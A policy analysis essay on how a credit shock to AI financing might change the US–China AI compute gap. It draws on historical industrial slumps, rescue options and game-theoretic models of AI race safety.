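The memory chip market has a similar cycle. DRAM, the main working memory in computers, is so standardized that customers mostly buy on price. Prices collapsed in 2007 and 2008, and Qimonda, a German company with about a tenth of the world market, filed for insolvency in January 2009. A planned rescue of 325 million euros, partly from the state of Saxony, was less than Qimonda needed.

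Elpida, Japan's last large DRAM maker, received government-backed funding in 2009 but filed for bankruptcy in February 2012 with debts of about $5.5 billion. A strong yen had made its chips expensive abroad. Samsung could pay for new factories out of its phone and television profits, and its share of the DRAM market rose from about 30% in 2008 to about 40% in 2012.

State money had mixed results. Elpida received it but still failed. South Korea's Hynix survived the 2001 slump only because its creditors, some of them state-controlled banks, gave up much of what it owed them. The US and the EU then put duties on its chips. The company is now SK Hynix, a leading maker of high-bandwidth memory.

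The American company Micron also gained by buying Elpida in 2013, which left Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix with nearly the whole market. Export controls now stop all three from selling Huawei their best memory.

### What the winners had in common

All these industries are well known because a challenger won, so they show what made winning possible but can't show how often a challenger with steady finance fails.

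| | Solar panels | Telecom equipment | Displays and memory | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could rivals copy the product? | Yes | Yes, with shared technology and hired engineers | Yes, within a few years | Mostly, about six months late |
| Could they buy the equipment to make it? | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Not the best chips |
| Did cost decide who won? | Yes | Largely | Largely | In everyday uses, but less in the hardest ones |
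| How often did the leading product change? | Slowly | About once a decade | Every few years | Every few months |

Access to equipment mattered a great deal in solar. Platzer notes that panel makers bought most of their factory machines from American and European companies such as Applied Materials and Roth & Rau, so a Chinese company with a loan could order much the same production line as a German competitor. American government researchers estimated that producing in China had an inherent cost advantage of at most 1%, which was less than the cost of shipping to the United States. Chinese companies won mainly by building more and larger factories, which loans could finance.

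First Solar, the American company that did best, made a different type of panel by its own process, so rivals could not just order the machines to make it. But Solyndra also had its own technology, and it went bankrupt because its panels cost too much.

### Electric cars

Electric cars are a more recent example of state money creating a leading industry, although no Western slump was involved. According to Leia Wang, about 500 electric car ventures appeared in China between 2015 and 2019, helped by subsidies and tax breaks, and roughly 400 closed after subsidies began to shrink. The survivors had learned to build cars very cheaply. In 2025 BYD passed Tesla as the largest seller of battery-electric cars, selling about 38% more.

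If Chinese companies could overtake Tesla while American investors were giving it almost unlimited money, they might have overtaken German solar companies even without the 2008 crisis. This makes it harder to blame Western downturns for the earlier losses.

### The case that AI resembles solar

Wang sees the same pattern beginning in AI. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, many of them nearly identical. A price war then cut the price developers pay to use a model by more than 90%, and usage on China's public clouds in the first half of 2025 was nearly five times that of all of 2024. Many of the companies will fail, as many car makers did, and the survivors are already looking for customers abroad.

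Open-weight models and distillation also make AI fairly easy to copy. Customers can often switch models far faster than a phone company can replace its network, so in a credit shock cheap Chinese models could spread much as cheap solar panels did.

Companies that lose customers can eventually lose their technical lead, because sales pay for research. ITIF estimates that if Ericsson and Nokia had all of Huawei's and ZTE's sales, the industry would spend 20% more on research. Georgetown University's CSET calls 5G a "cautionary tale" for AI and other new industries, and concludes that governments must support strategic technologies when private companies see more profit elsewhere.

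### The case that it does not

In 2009, a Chinese solar company could turn a loan into a modern factory in about a year, because Western equipment makers were free to sell to it and the slump gave them a strong reason to. Export controls now block most Western sales of AI chips to China, so a loan helps a Chinese AI laboratory much less than it helped a solar company.

Frontier models also become outdated faster than solar panels. A panel that was competitive in 2010 still produced useful electricity in 2012, and a company could keep making it and cut the cost each year. A frontier model loses its place within months, so a laboratory that wants to lead must repeatedly pay for new chips and experiments. Being able to supply last year's model cheaply doesn't help much with that. A laboratory that does so may still win many customers, as ITIF thinks Huawei did without having the best technology.

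America's strongest companies are also much richer than the companies that failed in the earlier slumps. Lucent had lent its cash to customers who went bankrupt, and Qimonda had no other business to cover its losses. Google is more like Samsung, which could pay for new factories with profits from its other businesses, or Ericsson, whose owners were willing to wait for a recovery. In an AI slump, the company best placed to buy machines cheaply and hire laid-off engineers could easily be American, as Micron was in 2013.

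The comparison with past downturns seems more likely to fail than to hold for frontier models over the next year or two, but more likely to hold for sales of ordinary models. Chipmaking moves slowly enough for long-term funding to matter. Huawei took about a decade after the 2001 crash to become the largest company in its industry. If foreign memory makers stopped building factories in a slump and Beijing kept paying for CXMT's, China's memory shortage could be much less severe in the 2030s. But China would have to do without some of the best foreign machines, which Korean companies were free to buy in the 1990s.

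## How far would the gap close, with and without an American rescue?

A credit shock reduces how many new chips companies buy, but the chips they already own keep running. Suppose American companies have 100 units of AI compute installed and plan to add 150 in the next year. If a shock cuts the additions by 40%, they add 90 and finish with 190 units instead of 250. That is 24% less than they planned, but almost double what they started with.

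The same cut would matter less in an industry that grew slowly. If the companies had planned to add only 50 units, losing 40% of them would have left 130 units instead of 150, or 13% fewer. When a stock triples in a year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old, so a bad year for building leaves it much smaller than planned.

The effect would also take a few months to appear. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but perhaps only 16 million were running, because servers take time to assemble and install. Even if lending had stopped then, most of the other 4 million would probably have started running in the first months of 2026.

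### Two formulas

Let R0 be the compute ratio today, a the factor by which American compute grows each year, and c the same factor for China. After T years the ratio is:

R0 × (a/c)^T

China's compute is now 1/R0 of America's and grows by a factor of c each year. It will therefore reach America's current level in ln R0 / ln c years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The United States will usually have more compute by then, so China may still be behind.

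The cases below start from an illustrative ratio of eight.

| American growth (a) | Chinese growth (c) | Ratio after two years | Years for China to reach today's American level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 18 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 8 | 5.1 |

In the second row, the ratio after two years is 8 × (1.5/2)², or 4.5. If American compute had kept tripling each year, the ratio would have been 18. If China's compute tripled each year while America's grew 1.5-fold, the ratio would fall to two.

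The last two rows end with the same ratio, eight, but very different delays. If both countries triple their compute every year, China reaches today's American level in 1.9 years. If a worldwide slump slows both countries' growth to 1.5 times a year, China needs 5.1 years. So a shock that also slowed Chinese building could leave China further behind in time, even if the ratio did not change.

### Measured growth

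The measured ratio is about seven when chips are counted by location. It is lower when the count covers all the chips Chinese companies can use, including rented ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every source and gets 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about a million of them rented abroad. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, inferred from what Chinese models need, is almost the same. A total of 2.8 million would make the ratio about five, but ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million allows anything from three to eight.

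World AI compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year, according to Epoch AI. Most of that capacity is American, so 2.6 is a reasonable value for a.

Chinese growth is harder to estimate. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents inside its borders at the end of 2025, about a third of them smuggled, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Huawei should add 880,000 in 2026. Other Chinese chip designers might add 150,000 and licensed Nvidia chips 80,000. Smugglers brought in about 480,000 in 2025, but the authorities have since broken up several large operations, so 400,000 is a plausible guess for 2026. These additions total about 1.5 million, so c is about 1.75.

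China's computing capacity will probably grow more slowly in 2027. Its stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory is running out, and Nvidia has left Chinese data-center sales out of its latest quarterly forecast, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). To grow 1.5-fold, China would have to add about 1.75 million H100-equivalents that year, twice what Huawei will make in 2026. In an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire assumed that Huawei would double its chip production in 2027 and still found its output falling from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%. A c of 1.5 may therefore be too high.

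On these figures the American lead in compute is growing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes the opposite, with China's share of world compute rising from 11% to about 15% by 2031. It measures compute by electricity use, which somewhat overstates China's share because Chinese chips do less work per watt. But if the trend is right, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall slowly even without a shock.

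### How bad would the shock have to be?

Suppose American companies started 2026 with 100 units of compute and end it with 260. Chip performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, so the spending that bought 160 units in 2026 would buy 208 in 2027. If spending also doubled, as Morgan Stanley's forecast for the largest companies roughly implies, they would add 416 units and end 2027 with 676, again 2.6 times what they had at the start of the year.

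Spending seems unlikely to double again in 2028. Epoch AI thinks it could keep growing at that pace only if AI began to speed up the whole economy. A 25% increase in spending would be enough to double American compute that year, so the no-shock case below multiplies American compute by 2.6 in 2027 and by 2.0 in 2028.

Only a very severe shock would reduce the American growth factor to 1.5. American compute would still grow 1.8-fold in 2027 if spending stayed at its 2026 level. Spending would have to fall almost 40% below that level, or about 70% below what Morgan Stanley expects, for growth to drop to 1.5-fold.

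The table starts from a ratio of seven at the end of 2026 and assumes Chinese growth of 1.5 a year unless it gives another figure.

| Case | American growth in 2027 and 2028 | Ratio at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 2.6, then 2.0 | 16 |
| Neoclouds lose their funding and additions fall 5% in 2027 | 2.52, then 2.0 | Just under 16 |
| Bond markets close to hyperscalers for 2027 and additions fall 30% | 2.12, then 2.0 | 13 |
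| Two-year crunch | 1.5, then 1.5 | 7 |
| Two-year crunch that also slows China to 1.4 | 1.5, then 1.5 | 8 |
| Two-year crunch, and American chip sales let China double each year | 1.5, then 1.5 | 4 |

The 30% cut is based on Goldman Sachs's forecast that hyperscalers will borrow $440 billion in 2027, just under a third of the spending Morgan Stanley expects. Losing all of that borrowing for a year would be a historic event in the bond market, but the ratio would still nearly double.

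The ratio falls below its present level only in the last row, where Washington changes its chip policy. To double its compute twice, China would need about 3.5 million new H100-equivalents in 2027 and 7 million in 2028, and American companies would have to supply most of them. The January 2026 rule would have allowed perhaps a million.

Selling China better chips could narrow the gap without any credit shock. IFP estimated that if Washington had banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and smuggling had stopped, the United States would have gained 31 times as much new compute as China. With sales of the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, it would have gained less than four times as much. If new compute kept arriving at four to one, the ratio of installed compute would also move toward four to one.

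### Why the lag in models is shorter

If China's compute grew 1.5-fold a year, it would take 4.8 years to reach the present American level. Yet Chinese models are only about six months behind, partly because ideas spread through papers, distillation and the mere knowledge that something works.

Most American compute also has little to do with frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. With Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta included, the share is probably still less than half. Much of the rest goes to selecting advertisements and videos, running smaller companies' models or serving other cloud customers.

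A laboratory's compute can therefore grow even when the national total does not. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. This gave Anthropic a great deal of compute without requiring any new chips. A credit shock would probably lead to more deals like this, because companies short of cash would want to rent out their compute.

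This room for growth is temporary. If two laboratories have 20% of the world's compute and their share grows by a third each year, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as factories made chips. A shock in 2027 would therefore harm frontier models less than an equally large one in 2031.

Laboratories can also move chips from serving customers to training. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of computing capacity and uses 40 for training and research. It had planned to grow to 250 units, with 100 for training and research, but a shock leaves it with 190. If it still uses 100 for training and research, it has 90 left for customers. That is more than the 60 it uses for them now, but 40% less than the 150 it had planned, when it badly needs revenue.

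By a rough calculation, the two-year crunch would shrink the American lead from six months to about two and a half. It would leave American compute at 43% of what it would have been, a loss equal to ten and a half months of growth at the 2026 pace. If half of American progress comes from more compute and half from better ideas, the United States would lose a little over five months of progress. China would lose a third as much, assuming a third of its progress comes from following American laboratories, so the lead would shrink by about three and a half months. If American laboratories moved enough chips into training to halve their loss, the lead would be a little over four months.

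The 50% share of progress attributed to compute is only an assumption. If all progress came from compute, the crunch would eliminate the whole lead by this calculation, but China's own chip shortage would then also slow its progress far more than the calculation accounts for.

### Who would need rescuing?

A rescue meant to protect the American lead could let some borrowers fail. The five big hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. As long as they keep building, the failure of a few neoclouds would hurt lenders and shareholders much more than it would set back the development of frontier models.

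Until recently, the hyperscalers would have needed no help. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that their combined capital spending is on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, which would leave them partly dependent on lenders.

The Federal Reserve could help them fastest. On March 23, 2020, early in the pandemic, it announced that it would buy corporate bonds for the first time. Companies soon sold record amounts of new bonds, weeks before the Fed bought any. It eventually bought about $14 billion out of a possible $750 billion, since investors had mainly wanted to know that there would be a buyer.

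The Fed needs the Treasury secretary's approval for such a program and cannot design it for a single company or lend to an insolvent one. The 2020 program was mostly for companies with high credit ratings. A similar program would suit Amazon and Alphabet but leave out CoreWeave. AI companies made up 5.14% of the main index of highly rated corporate bonds in late October, up from 2.73% at the start of 2025, according to Bank of America figures in MarketWatch. If the Fed bought $100 billion of bonds in proportion to the index, only about $5 billion would go to AI companies, so the program would help them mostly by calming investors.

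The Fed would be less willing to act if inflation were high. It raised interest rates in September 2026, and buying bonds would work against the increase. If a jump in long-term government rates caused the shock, as Sharma expects, the Fed might have to choose between helping borrowers and controlling prices.

### Intel and the "backstop"

The US government has already bought a stake in one struggling technology company, paying $8.9 billion for almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. The deal came 11 days after Intel's chief executive met President Trump, so the government can arrange such a purchase quickly. But it used money that Congress had already approved, including $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had won but not yet received. Intel got very little money that it had not been expecting. The $8.9 billion is also only about 1% of what the hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026.

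In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said a government "backstop" could help finance the company's data centers. She meant a guarantee that the government would repay lenders if the borrower could not. After an outcry she said OpenAI was not seeking one, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, saying the United States had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place.

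Sacks's argument is good if a single laboratory gets into trouble, but weaker in a general credit crunch, when all five might have to cut back at once. Later that month he wrote that the country "can't afford to go backwards" on AI investment. *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter from The People United, treats this remark as a sign that a rescue is coming. That is a lot to infer from one phrase, but the remark does suggest that the White House would find it hard not to intervene.

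A federal guarantee would greatly increase a developer's return. At 10% interest, the $1.6 billion building loan described earlier costs $210 million a year and leaves the developer a return of 5%. With a guarantee, the rate might be 6%, which would lower the yearly payment to about $165 million and raise the return to about 20%.

The public would take on the risk instead. If the government guaranteed $100 billion of loans as risky as CoreWeave's, late-November prices for default insurance imply a loss of about $40 billion, though such prices tend to overstate the risk. Federal agencies generally need Congress to fund the losses they expect on new guarantees, so a large program would usually need a vote.

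OpenAI had also asked the White House in October 2025 to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. A company normally gets such a credit only once a site is operating, so it would do little for a developer that runs out of money halfway through construction. It could also cost as much as $245 billion a year at the hyperscalers' 2026 level of spending.

### Public stakes in AI companies

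In 2026 the debate shifted from government guarantees to government ownership. According to 虎嗅网, Allison describes an unusual alliance of Trump, the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Altman, all trying to make the government a major shareholder in the leading AI companies. The People United reports that OpenAI offered the government a stake worth billions of dollars, and that Trump called such stakes "a beautiful thing."

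A government stake directly helps a company survive only if the government pays for it. If OpenAI gave the government existing shares, the public would share in its future profits, but OpenAI would have no more cash for chips. If the Treasury bought $50 billion of new shares, OpenAI could spend the money at once. Even a free stake might make lenders more confident, because they would expect the government to protect its investment. That expectation would act as a kind of guarantee, though no one would have voted for it or set a limit on it.

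Some conservatives strongly dislike the idea of government stakes. In *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, published in the right-wing magazine *The New American*, Kyrylenko (2026) warns that they would concentrate even more power in Washington. They would also create a conflict of interest, because a government that owned shares in chipmakers would profit from sales to China. Those sales could narrow the gap by more than the rescue had preserved.

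### What would the new Congress do?

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. On October 28, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters proposed a resolution opposing federal rescues of AI companies and of financial institutions made insolvent by AI investments. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) reports that Casar wants a vote early in the new Congress. Waters is the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees banks, so she is in line to lead it.

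The resolution calls for failing companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy, in which a company either keeps operating while it renegotiates its debts (Chapter 11) or closes and sells its assets to repay creditors (Chapter 7). The chips could remain usable either way, though a sale might leave them idle for a few months. Without a rescue, the United States would therefore lose some future construction but very little existing compute.

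Casar and Waters also want AI companies and their lenders to disclose more about their debts and their dealings with each other. Disclosure could help prevent a panic, but it could also start one if the figures were worse than investors expected.

The resolution would be non-binding and leave existing law unchanged, so the Fed could still buy bonds and the Treasury could still use money it already controls. It would mainly signal that Congress would refuse new guarantees, tax credits or large share purchases.

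Opposition to a bailout crosses party lines. *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that Democrats could build a lasting majority if they refused to help the industry. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer's report for the Open Markets Institute, urges officials to prepare now for the industry's demands. *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, argues that Republicans should oppose a bailout too.

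Still, opposition to a rescue may fade once a crisis begins. On September 29, 2008, two weeks after Lehman Brothers failed, the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue for the banks. Share prices plunged, and four days later the House approved one. A future Congress might also change its mind if AI losses threatened banks, insurers and pensions. It would have much less reason to if only neoclouds and their lenders were failing. So a rescue is most likely in a general credit crunch, when American AI would also need it most.

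The government might also help AI companies without calling it a rescue. *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) describes the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act as "loaded up with giveaways to the AI sector." Faster permits would help many American sites more than cheap loans would, because those sites lack permission or power rather than money. But faster permits would not help a company whose loan falls due in three months.

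| Tool | Time before it helps | Who gains most | Does it need a new law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed bond purchases | Days to weeks | Hyperscalers | No |
| A stake bought with existing funds | Weeks | One or two chosen companies | No |
| Loan guarantees | Several months to a year | Neoclouds and developers | Usually |
| Tax credit for data centers | A year or more | Companies that finish their sites | Yes |
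| Faster permits | Two years or more | Sites without permits or power | Mostly |
| Ordinary bankruptcy | Weeks to months | Whoever takes over the chips | No |

The times are rough estimates.

### What a rescue would change

If the bond market closes to hyperscalers in January 2027 and a promise from the Fed reopens it in April, additions for the year fall by about 7.5% instead of 30%. The rescue case for the two-year crunch assumes a slower and more expensive rescue that brings American growth back to 2.0 in 2028. The next table uses the earlier assumptions, including a six-month starting lead. Its last column assumes laboratories halve the loss by moving chips into training.

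| Case | Compute ratio at the end of 2028 | Lead if laboratories cannot move chips | Lead if they halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 16 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Neoclouds lose their funding | Just under 16 | 5.9 months | 5.9 months |
| Bond market closed for a year | 13 | 5.1 months | 5.6 months |
| The same, with a Fed rescue after three months | 15 | 5.8 months | 5.9 months |
| Two-year crunch | 7 | 2.5 months | 4.2 months |
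| The same, with a rescue in the second year | 9 | 3.7 months | 4.8 months |

The decimals come from the arithmetic and are much more precise than the assumptions behind them. Measurements of the present lead already range from four to eight months, so the shock's effect in most of these rows would be too small to notice.

Rescuing the neoclouds would make almost no difference to the American lead. If the bond market closed, the US would lose less than a month of its lead, and a quick promise from the Fed would prevent most of that loss. In the two-year crunch, even a successful rescue would recover only about a third of the lost lead, because money that arrives in 2028 cannot buy chips that Nvidia and its suppliers did not make in 2027.

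## Would a narrower gap make the race more dangerous?

A smaller American lead would probably make the race somewhat more dangerous, because a lab with a rival close behind has less time to test a model before releasing it. How much more dangerous depends on how badly each side wants to win, and on whether the gap narrowed because China sped up or because the United States slowed down. A credit shock would mostly slow the United States, which would also give safety researchers more time.

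### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

The best-known model of this problem is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

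A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's ability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options:

- It can let the leader win. It then gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) on average.
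- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That is also its chance of success, so overtaking is worth almost s − Δ.

The follower overtakes if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose safety of up to Δ/e without being overtaken, or complete safety if its lead is at least e.

With an enmity of 0.8, a leader who is ahead by 0.6 can keep its safety at 0.75. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.15, which would give it a 15% chance of a payoff of 1. Letting the leader win gives the follower a 75% chance of a payoff of 0.2, which is worth the same. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the leader can keep its safety at only 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 75%.

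| Lead | Safety the leader can afford if e = 0.8 | If e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

Halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. A large enough lead can also shrink somewhat without reducing safety, as in the last column, where it falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

Otherwise safety falls in proportion to the lead. If months of lead translate directly into Δ, the earlier estimates of how far the gap would narrow imply that closing the bond market to hyperscalers for a year would reduce safety by at most 15%, and that the two-year crunch would reduce it by roughly 30% to 60%. That assumption is highly uncertain, because nobody has measured Δ or e for real laboratories.

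### Who is close behind?

The United States has several leading laboratories, and the nearest rival to the best one is often another American company. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on an unpublished coding test when Chinese models were months behind.

Suppose the leading laboratory is 0.1 ahead of an American rival with an enmity of 0.3, and 0.6 ahead of a Chinese rival with an enmity of 0.8. The American rival limits the leader's safety to 0.33, whereas the Chinese rival alone would limit it to 0.75. If the Chinese laboratory closes to within 0.2, the leader's safety falls from 0.33 to 0.25, a much smaller drop than in the two-team version. If a credit shock instead forced the American rival out of the race and let the Chinese laboratory close only to 0.4, the leader's safety would rise to 0.5.

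Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, also describes two separate races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. The race among companies may be quite dangerous by itself. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories going from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, the transition takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common limit on how much compute goes to research, it takes 69 months and the chance is about 4%.

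Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not evidence that racing is this dangerous. When one laboratory speeds up, it improves its own odds of winning the commercial prize but shares the added danger with everyone else. The more useful result, from a calculation that does not involve China, is that at the 75% level, removing the contest for this prize eliminates over 90% of the difference in risk between racing and the common limit.

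### Is China running the same race?

The model also assumes that both teams want the same prize. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese policymakers and most of China's AI industry care more about making models efficient, getting people to use them, and putting AI into physical products. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, made the same argument to the House committee on China in April 2026. Some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about building artificial general intelligence (AGI).

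*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) agrees that China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, at least in public. It quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." In 2024, for example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

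This is fairly good evidence about China's present priorities, but those priorities could change. Chan thinks China holds them partly because it is short of compute and capital. If Washington sold China many more chips after a crash, more Chinese companies might decide that AGI was within reach. Rendall and colleagues also think China may feel forced to race if it comes to believe the United States is racing.

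Mistaken beliefs about a rival can be dangerous too. If the American lead is 0.2 and China's enmity is 0.4, but Washington thinks that enmity is 0.8, the United States settles for a safety level of 0.25. It could have chosen 0.5 and still kept China from overtaking.

### Does being first matter?

The Harvard economist Jason Furman doubts that the AI race has a finish line. Interviewed in *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), he compares frontier models to ever-faster cars, much as Baker does, and thinks only a few users need the extra speed. He also doubts that one company will take most of the market. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but a person who uses Claude loses nothing when a friend uses ChatGPT.

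If Furman is right about commerce, a laboratory that comes second loses fairly little, so enmity is low. At e = 0.2, even a lead of 0.2 allows complete safety. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, go further and argue that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth pursuing.

But Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model "just may not work." Governments care most about those uses. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races between states are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. So a narrower gap could alarm governments even if it had little effect on their companies that sell chatbots.

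### When rivals hold back

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. Models in which they can respond give quite different results. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time, up to a maximum of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g. Once the more capable AI model gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The hazard is the rate at which disaster then strikes.

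A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability grows, and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability grows. The example column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Hazard | In the example | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Race |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Hold back, at least if safety is not too far behind |

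In the middle row, a leader may let its rival catch up. The leader advances only as fast as safety does until the two are level, and then both continue at that pace. It accepts this because it expects the follower to hold back too. In one of the paper's examples, if the leader expected the follower to keep racing, slowing down would be worth 0.3396 per unit of current profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing immediately.

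In this model, a narrower gap can bring mutual restraint closer, the opposite of Armstrong's result. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. For the results to apply, both governments would have to believe the danger is high, and the White House has shown little sign of believing it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic about whether fear of catastrophe would restrain competitors. It argues that a catastrophe would hurt them all equally, so it cancels out when each one compares acting now with waiting. Even an enormous danger would then deter nobody. This seems right only if one side's restraint would hardly change the chance of disaster. With two countries far ahead of all the others, each side's restraint should change it considerably.

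There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

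Players did not behave significantly more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, which contradicted the researchers' main prediction. In tests the researchers had not planned in advance, the odds of an unsafe move were roughly 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. Those tests also showed that players who were behind took more risks and those who were ahead took fewer, though this result was weaker. If governments behave similarly, a narrower gap could make Washington more reckless and Beijing less so, but the players risked only their own winnings.

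### How long would a lead last?

A six-month lead does not necessarily mean that China would catch up six months after American laboratories stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly by its own research and partly by copying. Copying slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. If the follower copies a share δ of the gap each month, it catches a halted leader in

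ln(1 + u) / δ months,

where u is the progress it makes by copying divided by the progress it makes alone, measured when the leader stops.

In Gan's main case, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up because 81% of its initial progress comes from copying. Gan derived that share from the AI Futures Project's guess that catching up would take about a year. If a third of Chinese progress comes from following, as the earlier estimates of the gap assumed, Gan's formula gives a catch-up time of about seven months.

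Why the gap narrows therefore matters as well as how much. In a simplified version of the 12-month case, halving the gap in ability would still leave the leader about eight months. But a follower that had as much compute as the leader and did not rely on copying could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Large American chip sales could greatly strengthen China's position while its newest models still looked six months behind.

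### What a credit shock would change

If China narrowed the gap by building faster, dangerous systems would arrive sooner and the leader would have less time to spare. A credit shock would narrow it mainly by delaying American systems. In Gan's model, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later level of ability by almost two-thirds. A two-year crunch could set American laboratories back by roughly five months, and if safety research continued normally, that extra time would cut the danger by about a third.

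Slower development could also make restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model. With a constant hazard of 0.9, both racing and restraint are possible in the example above. If a shock cut both firms' top speed by a quarter and safety kept advancing at 0.5, the limits in the table would fall to 0.25 and 0.5. The hazard would then be above both limits, so racing would no longer make sense for either firm. A shock that slowed only the American firm would have a less predictable effect.

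These benefits could equal or exceed the harm from a smaller lead, but they depend on laboratories protecting their safety research, which uses the same chips and money as their other work.

### A gap that is hard to see

A shock would also make the gap harder to measure. Laboratories might release models early to earn money, and compute would change hands in private deals. Rivals might not know which American laboratories were in trouble.

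In Armstrong's model, not knowing the size of the gap often makes the race safer. Suppose the leader thinks its lead is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, and e = 0.8. If it knew which, it would choose safety of 0.25 or 0.75, and the chance of disaster would average 50%. If it doesn't know, its best choice on average is 0.75. Half the time, a follower who knows the true gap overtakes it, but only has to cut its own safety to about 0.55. Across both cases, the chance of disaster averages 35%.

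A government that could not bear to lose would instead assume the lead was 0.2 and choose a safety level of 0.25 every time, which would raise the chance of disaster to 75%.

Hidden progress is also a problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm that secretly breaks from mutual restraint can build a lead before its rival notices. Their model seems closer to reality, in which both countries keep responding to each other for years. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so each side could enter a crisis believing it was stronger.

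### Laboratories short of money

A laboratory that needs new investors by spring has a strong reason to release its next model in February instead of spending three more months testing it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that the capital behind the companies "bets on speed," and that each company can slow only itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that much safety research consists of measuring risks. Those measurements help only if a laboratory is willing to stop when the results are bad, and a laboratory that is running out of cash is least able to do so.

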